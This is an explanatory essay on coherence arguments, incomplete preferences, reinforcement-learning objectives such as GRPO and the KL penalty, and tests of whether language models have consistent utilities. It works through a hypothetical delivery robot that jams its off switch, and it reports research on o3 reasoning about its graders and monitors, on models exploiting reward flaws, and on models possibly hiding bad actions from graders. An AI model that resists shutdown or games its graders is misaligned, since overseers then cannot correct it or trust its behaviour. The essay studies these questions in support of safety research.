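The robot would take the ring road at the last stage, so at the second stage it would effectively be choosing between the park and the ring road, and it would take the park. At the first stage it is therefore choosing between the bridge for 1 euro and the park for free. It prefers the bridge, so it pays the euro, even though it could have got the same permit for free by waiting.

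The robot could avoid the loss by planning to wait for the free bridge permit and keeping to the plan. This is resolute choice again, and it would require the robot to take the bridge at the last stage even though it prefers the ring road. Gustafsson assumes that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Anyone who rejects that assumption can have cyclic preferences without losing money, but must sometimes act against a preference.

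### Pumps for the other axioms

Gustafsson gives arguments of this kind for all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The robot with the damage penalty illustrates the argument for independence. Before inspecting the parcel, it scores the fast route 7 points above the slow one, but it would switch to the slow route if it found the parcel intact. If it foresees this, it will accept a loss of up to 7 points to lock itself into the fast route before the inspection, even though it could take the fast route without that loss by not switching.

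Continuity is harder to defend in this way. A robot that ranks plans by comparing lists of expected utilities, in order of priority, applies the same standard to every plan, so it never pays for something it could have free. Its extreme caution may be a poor policy, but the robot loses nothing by its own standards.

The pump for completeness, which the philosopher Ruth Chang described in 1997, uses the small-improvement test. The robot's owner had no preference between the slow route and the fast one, even when the fast route's chance of being on time rose from 0.85 to 0.86. Suppose the robot acts on her preferences and holds a booking for the improved fast route. A dealer offers to swap it for the slow route, and the robot may agree because it has no preference between the two. The dealer then offers to swap the slow route for the ordinary fast route, and the robot may agree again, which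 leaves it with a worse version of the booking it started with.

Completeness matters more than the other axioms here because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume it. If the money-pump argument for completeness fails, those arguments depend on an unsupported premise.

### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems cited for the coherence argument don't prove what it requires. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's is about losses. Dutch book arguments are, since they show how a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

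The closest candidate is the complete class theorem from statistics. It concerns an agent that chooses its actions based on what it observes, without knowing which of several circumstances holds. Roughly, it establishes that the agent's policy maximises expected utility under some assignment of nonzero probabilities to the circumstances if and only if no other policy does better in at least one circumstance and no worse in the others. But the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, two of the axioms that the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

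The remaining arguments, the money pumps, depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley observes that the robot in the pump for completeness could equally well refuse each swap, because it has no preference either way. He proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down, which always avoids the loss. Under this rule, a robot that has given up the improved fast route for the slow one refuses the ordinary fast route.

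The rule never makes such an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which choices are coming. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between B and C, and B is worse than A. The rule then requires it to choose C, which would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. In that case, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A because both later options were worse.

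If the robot's preferences are cyclic, the rule makes it refuse a trade it wants. After the first trade with the permit dealer, the robot has the ring road with 9 euros and would prefer the park with 8. The rule forbids it to accept the park because it has already turned down the bridge with 10. Thornley's defence therefore protects incomplete preferences but not cyclic ones.

### Replies on behalf of completeness

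Yudkowsky replied that he would swap the incomparable goods in whichever direction completed the pump, since an agent with no preference between them would have no reason to object. This doesn't answer the argument, because an agent that follows Thornley's rule would object to the last swap because of what it turned down earlier.

A better reply is that real agents rarely know what they will be offered next. A robot that turns down a good option hoping for another may be left only with options worse than the one it gave up, all of which the rule forbids. Thornley would blame the loss on the robot's ignorance. His critics blame its preferences too, since a robot with a fixed exchange rate between lateness and damage would need less foresight to avoid contradicting itself.

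Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* that completeness seemed quite reasonable to him. He asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Other readers suggested a system that would need too many resources to work out a preference between every pair of options, and a system that has learned human values, including the gaps in them.

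Suppose Ana and Ben share the robot, and it changes its route only if neither of them loses by it. The slow route delivers the parcel late, which has a utility of 0.8 for Ana and 0.9 for Ben. The ordinary fast route is worth 0.85 to both, so Ana prefers it and Ben prefers the slow one. If the robot starts with the slow route, it refuses to switch even to an improved fast route worth 0.86. If it starts with the ordinary fast route, it refuses to switch to the slow one. A single utility for "late" would have to be at least 0.86 to fit the first refusal and at most 0.85 to fit the second. So the robot doesn't maximise any one expected utility, yet no dealer can money-pump it, because no swap leaves either owner worse off.

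John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has used committees like this to explain how a financial market can offer no sure profits without behaving like a single expected utility maximiser. He later argued that such committees still waste opportunities. Suppose that in one kind of swap Ben gains 0.3 and Ana loses 0.1, that another kind does the reverse, and that each is equally likely to come up. Ana vetoes the first kind and Ben vetoes the second, although a policy of accepting both would gain each of them 0.1 on average. Sami Petersen replied that agents with incomplete preferences needn't be vulnerable in this way. A robot that plans ahead can adopt the better policy, because the pair has no joint preference against either swap. But the robot then trades Ana's interests against Ben's at a fixed rate on these swaps, as an agent with complete preferences would.

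Similarly, a single utility function may fit everything an observer sees a robot do under Thornley's rule. The robot that gave up the improved fast route and refused the ordinary one behaved as if "late" had a utility of 0.88. On another day it might make the opposite first choice and behave as if that utility were 0.7. One commentator described such an agent as picking a utility function at random and then acting on it. This supports the coherence argument, since each run of choices looks coherent. But the gaps still matter, because they affect what the agent will pay for before it has chosen.

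### Using incomplete preferences to allow shutdown

Thornley wants to use such gaps in preferences to keep an AI system from resisting being switched off. An agent with complete preferences usually prefers either that someone presses its off switch or that nobody does, and may act to bring that about. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. The agent would have no preference between being shut down early and late, but would still prefer doing its job well to doing it badly for however long it runs.

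Suppose the delivery robot's owner is equally likely to switch it off at noon, when it will have delivered 3 parcels, or at six, when it will have delivered 8. The robot could spend part of the morning jamming the switch. It would then deliver one fewer parcel, but the chance of a noon shutdown would fall to 10 per cent.

| | Deliveries if off at noon | Deliveries if off at six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
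| Leave the switch alone | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Jam the switch | 2 | 7 | 6.5 |

A robot that maximises expected deliveries jams the switch, but the expected number is higher only because jamming makes a late shutdown more likely. Thornley's robot compares the options separately for each shutdown time, noon and six. Under a further condition in his proposal, it rejects an option if another does at least as well at every possible shutdown time and better at some. Leaving the switch alone is better at both times, so the robot doesn't jam it.

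Thornley and colleagues tested a training method for this in 2024, with simple agents that moved around small grids, collected coins and could press a button to delay the end of the episode. The reward shrank each time an agent repeated an episode length, so agents got the most reward by varying the length and collecting as much as possible within each one. The agents learned to do both. This is early evidence that training can produce the pattern, but the agents were far too simple to show whether a system that understood its off switch would avoid interfering with it.

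### When any behaviour maximises some utility

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted for the sake of argument that a very capable agent would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, but argued that we could infer almost nothing from this about what it would do.

Shah's argument relies on treating complete histories as outcomes. An observer can then assign a utility of 1 to each step at which the agent does what its policy prescribes and 0 to every other step, so any policy maximises expected utility over a fixed number of steps. One of Shah's examples is a robot that does nothing but twitch. It maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, but nobody would say that it was pursuing a goal or expect it to gather resources.

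The permit robot is also coherent by this standard. If the history in which it buys the ring road first, the park second and the bridge third has the highest utility, then the loss of 3 euros is part of the best possible result. A money pump argument therefore works only if we restrict what the agent cares about, for example to the permit and the money it has at the end.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, because preferences among lotteries can violate independence even when the outcomes are histories. And if we know what a system would do in many situations, we may find that no simple utility function fits. But Shah argues that the theorem doesn't show, without further premises, that an intelligent system will pursue goals in the world. He expects people to build goal-directed systems, but for reasons to do with what they want from AI.

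AI Impacts accepts this logic. Wentworth agrees that we can always invent a utility function to fit a system's behavior, but replies that the interesting question is whether the system wastes a resource we chose in advance, such as money or energy. A bacterium has to use energy efficiently to survive, so a theorem about efficient use may predict something about how it searches for food. Shah agrees that coherence theorems have content in such cases, but objects to applying them to an AI system when all we know is that it is intelligent.

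### Whether training supplies the missing premise

Several years later, Yudkowsky replied under Shah's post that the objection missed how the argument works in practice. Almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles, and natural selection likewise works against such strategies in animals. A utility function over histories could justify paying to go round in a circle, but a system trained in such an environment would still be penalised for doing so.

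Another participant replied that this argument has two parts: developers will train AI systems to care about outcomes, and a capable system that cares about outcomes will have consistent preferences. He thought the first part was plausible, given how companies now train their systems, but said it was a prediction about developers that could turn out false. Shah's objection is compatible with an argument of this form. Some of the remaining disagreement was about words, since one participant used "coherence arguments" for both parts together and the other used it only for the second.

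They also disagreed about a classroom example, a pretend stock market in which bored students try to make prices spell out funny numbers and don't care how much play money they end with. Anyone who wanted to make a profit could easily do so. The first reader replied that the bored students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who acted coherently. That would happen if some students did want the money and if wealth gave them influence over prices. The example therefore works like training, favouring coherence only with respect to whatever determines which agents remain.

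Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing for circular preferences that lower a system's score during training. It is weaker for inconsistencies that don't affect the score, such as a circular preference among three routes that the system never has to choose between. How reward changes a policy in practice, and whether the resulting policy pursues outcomes at all, are separate questions.

### How strong is the pressure?

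An agent needs to be safe only from the money pumps it is likely to meet, not from every conceivable one. Fixing an inconsistency also takes effort. If the permit dealer calls once a year and takes 3 euros, a robot that spent a week revising its preferences might lose far more in missed deliveries. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales carefully set out the argument from exploitation and concluded that it fails, though he thinks the way it fails can teach us how to model advanced AI.

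AI Impacts lists what has to be true before the threat of loss changes an agent from within:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it is spread across many preferences.
- The likely loss is large enough to be worth attention.
- The agent responds to the loss by becoming more consistent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

The third condition is less obvious than it sounds. The permit robot approved of each of its three trades, which together gave away 3 euros. It could conclude that one of its preferences was a mistake, or that giving away 3 euros was good. Developers can also remove inconsistencies themselves, but AI Impacts doubts that coherence would be a separate motive for them, since they would mainly be trying to make the system want what they want.

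Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, nevertheless argues against Shah that the pressure favours goal-directed agents, meaning agents that consistently make certain outcomes more likely. She argues that an agent that removes an inconsistency will probably end up with preferences close to its original ones. For example, an agent that will trade a red ball for anything from 10 to 15 blue ones might give 15 blue balls for a red one and later trade it back for 10, losing 5 blue balls. The simplest repair is to settle on one exchange rate, perhaps 12 blue balls for a red one. The agent could also become coherent by coming to value that exact sequence of trades, as in Shah's construction, but there is little reason to expect this. The repaired agent wants much the same things as before but wastes less, so it pursues them more effectively.

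This is a plausible account of agents that already have something like preferences. Shah's examples don't count against it, because the twitching robot has nothing to lose and so no reason to change. But the account doesn't measure how strong the pressure to change is, and AI Impacts allows that it may often be too weak to matter. Wentworth has also said he knows of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent, and no one expects a real system to be more coherent than that.

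## What reinforcement learning algorithms optimise in practice

Whether training makes an AI system coherent depends on what the training algorithm does. The textbook algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return. In practice, the trained system may never calculate an expected return, and common adjustments change what the algorithm maximises.

### Planners and reactive policies

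MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019 to play board games and Atari video games, comes close to computing expected utilities. It learns a model that predicts the rewards and values that follow from possible moves. Before each move, it simulates many continuations, averages the predicted returns for each possible move, and examines the moves with the best averages more often. It then usually plays the move it has examined most.

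A policy network takes in the current situation and gives a probability for each action, without having to compare the actions' results first. A language model is one such network. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its state as the question plus the response so far, and its action as the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A large network could learn to compare plans internally, but producing a token doesn't require it. The reward matters only during training, when an algorithm uses it to adjust the network.

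### One policy-gradient update

Suppose the delivery robot's policy consists of two scores, one for each route, and the probability of taking a route is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Both scores start at 0, so each route has a probability of 50 per cent. The robot takes the fast route and receives a reward. The algorithm then changes each score by

step size × reward × slope of log π(fast)

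where π(fast) is the probability of the fast route, and the slope is how quickly its logarithm rises as that score rises. The slope is 0.5 for the fast route's score and −0.5 for the slow route's. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward of 1, the scores become 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of the fast route rises to 52.5 per cent. A reward of 10 would have raised it to 73.1 per cent, a reward of 0 would have left it alone, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 47.5 per cent.

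The reward therefore acts as a weight on the policy update, setting how far and in which direction the probability of the robot's chosen action changes. After the update, the policy consists of two new scores and contains no record of the reward.

This algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, explain why it raises the expected reward on average. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original quantity divided by that quantity, so

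Slope of expected reward = sum over actions a of R(a) × slope of π(a) = sum over actions a of π(a) × R(a) × slope of log π(a)

REINFORCE's average update is the last expression multiplied by the step size. If the fast route earns 8 and the slow route 6, even a trip on the slow route makes the robot more likely to take that route again. But trips on the fast route have a larger effect, so over many trips the policy shifts towards the fast route.

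Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the policy updates less erratic without changing their average. With a baseline of 7, the fast route has an advantage of 1 and the slow route an advantage of −1, so every trip shifts the policy toward the fast route.

If a language model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, REINFORCE amounts to ordinary supervised training on the model's own correct answers. Davis and Recht point out that the algorithm therefore has nothing to train on if the model never produces a correct answer.

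### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, samples several answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

| Rewards for four answers | After subtracting the average | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
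|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 7.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 10 for fixing a program that calculates drug doses and 1 for writing a good limerick. If one attempt in four succeeds at each task, GRPO reinforces both successes equally. It treats the rewards like the utilities of two people whose scales have no common unit. This is useful when the sizes of the rewards are accidental, but here it removes a difference in stakes that the developer intended.

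When GRPO samples only two answers per question, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards removes all information about magnitude, so a cardinal reward becomes an ordinal one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that only the sign of the difference between the two rewards remains. Rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of 1 and −1, and so do rewards of 0.51 and 0.50.

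GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can be harmful when outcomes are random. Suppose a model forecasts the probability that a bridge will be open, and its reward is minus the squared error of its forecast. The true probability is 0.8, and the model samples forecasts of 0.79 and 0.81. When the bridge is open, the reward for 0.81 is 0.008 higher. When the bridge is raised, the reward for 0.79 is 0.032 higher. Since the bridge is open four times as often, the two effects cancel, and the forecasts stay around 0.8. After GRPO's division, both differences are the same size, so the higher forecast is reinforced four times as often as the lower one, and the forecasts drift towards certainty. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) analyses this bias and links it to overconfidence. Without the division, the average advantage is proportional to the true advantage.

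Reward clipping had a similar effect in the Atari agents that DeepMind published from 2013. Because scores vary greatly from game to game, the developers turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet worth 10 points then counted as much as a ghost worth 200, so the agent earned no extra reward for eating a ghost instead of a pellet.

### The 2025 critiques and corrections

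Liu and colleagues identified two biases in GRPO. One comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. Very easy and very hard questions therefore get extra weight.

The second bias comes from a separate division by the length of each response. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token receives a weight of −0.0058 in an answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 in one of 1,000. The algorithm penalises long wrong answers less per token, so wrong answers tend to get longer during training. Researchers had often interpreted the growing length of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, as a sign of improving reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may explain part of the growth. They found the same division in several popular implementations of PPO, an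 older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. In their experiments, it stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer and maintained reasoning performance. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), this change makes updates noisier. *REINFORCE++* (2025) still divides, but by the spread of a whole batch of questions. Every task in the batch then has the same divisor, so the drug-dose program keeps its larger stakes.

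*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that comparing an answer with a small group of answers gives a biased estimate of its advantage if the algorithm skips groups in which all are right or all are wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation only rescales this bias, so dropping the division doesn't remove it.

### The objective implied by an algorithm

Davis and Recht worked out what several algorithms maximise when answers are graded only as right or wrong. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. Each algorithm maximises the average, over all questions, of some increasing function of p. The table shows each function and the weight it gives to a small increase in p, starting from three different values. The GRPO row assumes a large group, and the last row is an objective that a developer can choose deliberately.

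| Method | Function of p | Weight at 1% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Sampling until some answers are correct, then training on those | log p | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Pass-at-4 | 1 − (1 − p)⁴ | 3.9 | 0.5 | almost 0 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) confirms that Dr. GRPO maximises plain p, and that the extra weight on easy and hard questions is the slope of GRPO's arcsine function. This weighting can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A answers an easy question correctly 99 per cent of the time and a harder one 50 per cent of the time, while model B's rates are 90 and 60 per cent. B has the higher average accuracy, 75 per cent to 74.5, but A has the higher average score under GRPO's function, 2.26 to 2.14. No fixed utilities for right and wrong answers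 could reproduce all of this function's rankings, because expected utility rises in a straight line with the probability of success.

Pass-at-k counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose one model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while another has a 30 per cent chance of solving each question on any attempt. On a single attempt, the first model averages 50 per cent and the second 30 per cent. With four attempts, the first still solves half of the questions, but the second solves 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. Training for pass-at-k can therefore favour a model that varies its attempts over one that is right more often on a single attempt. This is sensible if a program can check every attempt, as with formal proofs, but not if a user will read only one answer.

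Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. They add that a model able to answer every question correctly would be optimal under all of them. For a model that can't, the choice matters because it affects which questions the model improves on first. They also give a recipe for weighting sampled answers to approximate whatever function a developer wants.

### The penalty for departing from a reference model

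When developers train a language model with a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the same model before this stage of training. The objective is

Expected reward − β × average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the probability of answer y under the new policy, π₀(y) is its probability under the reference model, and the average is over answers from the new policy. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. When a fixed rule checks the answers instead, this worry mostly disappears, and developers often drop the penalty.

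The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives the better answer 73 per cent of the time and the worse one 27 per cent. An expected utility maximiser that took these rewards as its utilities would always give the better answer. That policy would earn an expected reward of 1 here, but its penalty would be 0.69, for a score of 0.31. The 73 per cent policy scores 0.62, and even the unchanged reference model scores 0.50.

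The reference model's probabilities can outweigh the reward. If the better answer starts with a probability of 1 per cent, a reward advantage of 1 raises it only to 2.7 per cent. The scale of the rewards also matters. Doubling both rewards in the first example would raise the better answer's probability from 73 to 88 per cent, whereas doubling all utilities never changes what an expected utility maximiser does.

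This objective violates independence if we treat it as a preference over lotteries. Suppose both answers have a reward of 0. Always giving the first answer scores −0.69, and so does always giving the second. Independence therefore requires choosing between them at random to score −0.69 too, but it scores 0.

### An axiomatic defence of randomised choice

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, tries to reconcile such policies with expected utility theory by distinguishing chance from choice. He applies the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment, such as whether a bridge is open, and gives separate axioms for the agent's own randomisation. He studies a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, which is equivalent to the KL penalty with a reference policy that gives every action the same probability.

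One axiom requires the odds between two actions to depend only on the difference between their values, so adding a third route must not change the robot's odds of taking the fast route over the slow one. With at least three actions, only the exponential form meets this requirement. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Those two odds are equal, so doubling the difference in value squares the odds.

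A second axiom requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable. Pitis also assumes that better actions are more likely and that improving an action never makes the choice less valuable. Together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for environmental chance and dynamic consistency, these conditions hold exactly when the agent follows the exponential rule and values a choice at

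β × log(sum over actions a of e^(Q(a)/β))

where Q(a) is the value of taking action a. This quantity replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation, so the agent can still plan backwards.

With β = 1, a choice between two routes worth 10 each is worth 10.69. Pitis interprets the extra 0.69 as the value of being able to choose instead of having the outcome imposed. He acknowledges that his result depends heavily on the second axiom, and that he assumes the ability to choose is valuable without explaining why.

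The assumption has odd results when options are near-duplicates. A choice among ten identical lanes worth 10 each would be worth 12.3, more than a single road worth 12. In Pitis's example, a language model has eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase each other. The rule gives the ten paraphrases 91 per cent of the probability and the distinct response 9 per cent. He suggests grouping similar responses before applying the rule. Even where the axioms are reasonable, they don't determine β. Pitis also proves that a smaller bonus for randomness never lowers the agent's actual expected return.

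### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

An algorithm that maximises some function of reward can still produce an agent that pursues something other than reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not be about reward. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot develops habits of recognising, picking up and disposing of rubbish. If it later learns what the button does, it will use those habits to evaluate pressing it, and they don't favour doing so.

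One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours reaching red objects just as much as getting reward.

Turner's argument depends on the algorithm. Value iteration, which spreads the value of each reward backwards through the states that can lead to it, will send an agent across the world for a large enough reward, even one it has never experienced. Turner points out that real agents can't try everything, so the theorems that guarantee this behaviour don't apply to them. He later specified that his essay is about policy-gradient methods. A planner such as MuZero chooses actions by predicted reward, although its predictions may be wrong in situations it didn't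 encounter in training.

Experiments on goal misgeneralisation support the first half of the argument, that training can produce a goal other than the intended one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts a well-known case in which an agent received a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it, still competent but no longer collecting the reward. The agent was a small network with no concept of a reward process, so the experiment couldn't show whether a more capable system would pursue reward itself.

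Language models have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, because people have written a great deal about rewards and graders. Thoughts about reward could therefore be among the first things that training reinforces. Turner allows for this in his essay. In his example, someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes more motivated by reward. He wrote that he hadn't yet analysed how pretraining a language model would affect his argument.

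### Evidence of attention to the grader

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined a stage of reinforcement learning in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. During this stage, the model reasoned more and more about how tasks were graded or monitored. In alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in one test the model reasoned more about oversight while its reasoning stayed about the same length. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use, with confirmed cases in about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT responses.

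A model may reason about its grader without acting on that reasoning, so Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one style of code while users or developers prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then measured how often each copy used the first style. If the copies used it in 80 and 30 per cent of their programs, for example, the gap in favour of the grader would be 50 percentage points. Because the documents always give the grader and someone else opposite preferences, familiarity with a style alone should not produce a gap.

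The gap in favour of the grader grew across checkpoints from o3's training, again before safety training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In a test where finishing a coding task required breaking a promise, the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did. To check the method, the researchers applied it to an open model that others had trained to exploit flaws in its reward. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

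A model can exploit flaws without seeking reward. For example, a model that always skips difficult tests may do so from habit, without any representation of a grader. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a model that follows its grader values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Their results suggest that reward is relevant to what language models pursue, but they don't show that o3 would choose a higher number over a completed task, which is how Turner defines a reward optimiser. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, not in stealing the answers.

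More training may not correct a model that seeks reward. While a grader is watching, such a model can behave exactly like one that shares its developer's aims. Højmark and colleagues warn that if the developer penalises a bad action, the model may learn only that the grader dislikes it.

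## Testing whether language models have consistent utilities

Researchers can't determine what a language model pursues just from the reward used to train it, so they have also looked for goals in its choices. They offer a model many pairs of options and check whether a single utility function fits its answers. In these tests, a model counts as preferring A to B if it tends to pick A when a prompt offers both, regardless of what happens inside the network.

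### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring those whose outcomes were close in estimated utility and had appeared in few comparisons.

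They fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own mean utility μ and variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x 84 per cent of the time. If the variance of y is 3.5 instead, the figure falls to 69 per cent.

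The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit, and did so more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes showed circular preferences, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) likewise found that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 generally satisfied transitivity, with violations only in versions trained for chat or to follow instructions.

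Lotteries are a more demanding test. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare options such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" with other outcomes, and fitted a utility for each lottery from the answers. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and $0 has 0, this lottery should have a utility of 0.5. The average error was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The same was true for events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

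As in reward models, the sizes of the fitted utility differences are estimated from inconsistencies in the model's answers. They needn't match its choices among gambles, so a small error in predicting those choices is real evidence that expected utility describes them. The trend is towards a smaller error, but a model that comes close on average may still violate the axioms in particular cases.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and that these become more coherent with scale.

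### Testing the axioms directly

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several model families with questionnaires on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Some tasks stated a clear goal, while others left room for the model's own preferences. Each model's score was the share of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models that generated reasoning before answering scored consistently higher than models that answered immediately, which often failed even basic requirements.

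Tak and colleagues examined attitudes to risk more closely, mainly in Qwen-3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters. An agent that maximizes expected value would choose a 10 per cent chance of $100, which has an expected value of $10, over a certain $5. With reasoning on, Qwen switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. Its fitted utility for money was nearly linear, it weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities, and it gave losses little more weight than gains.

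Qwen showed strong ambiguity aversion, preferring a known 50 per cent chance of winning to a draw from an urn with an unknown mix of two colours. One such choice is compatible with Savage's axioms, because the model may assign the winning colour a probability below 50 per cent. The choices violate the axioms, as in Ellsberg's example, if the model also avoids the urn when the other colour wins.

Tak and colleagues present the move towards expected value as a finding about reasoning models in general, but much of their detailed evidence comes from this one small model. It is also unclear how much the finding reveals about preferences. The axioms don't require anyone to maximise expected money, but a model that multiplies each prize by its probability and picks the larger total satisfies all four for gambles over money. Such a model may just be doing arithmetic. When a prompt told Qwen to act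 afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds.

### Improving an option by degrees

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes doesn't show that a model's preferences extend to new outcomes. *Incoherent Values* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by making outcomes gradually better. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

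They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. A ladder about a new medicine, for example, might run from one that slightly eases a disease's symptoms to one that cures it. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. They compared every step with the same 30 statements, 20 times per pair, with the step shown first in half of the trials and the statement first in the other half. For each ladder and statement, the seven win rates form a curve, which passes if the rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows the share of curves that passed.

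| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, which agrees with Tak and colleagues' results. But the largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns, so coherence did not simply increase with scale within this family. Mazeika and colleagues found their trend by comparing models that also differed in age, developer and training.

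The test is strict because one small dip is enough to fail a curve. If each of the six moves up a ladder had an independent 90 per cent chance of preserving the order, only 53 per cent of curves would pass. A flat curve also passes, so a model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of one half at every step and score 100 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also measure whether the curves trend upwards. They also ask each model to compare the steps of a ladder with one another, because a model with unusual values might fail only because it consistently prefers the lower steps.

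A model can do well on Mazeika and colleagues' test and badly on the ladder test. Their list of outcomes is varied, so many pairs are far apart in utility, such as an asteroid impact and a free kayak, and a rough ranking is enough to predict those choices. Neighbouring steps of a ladder are much closer in utility, so predicting choices between them takes a more precise ranking.

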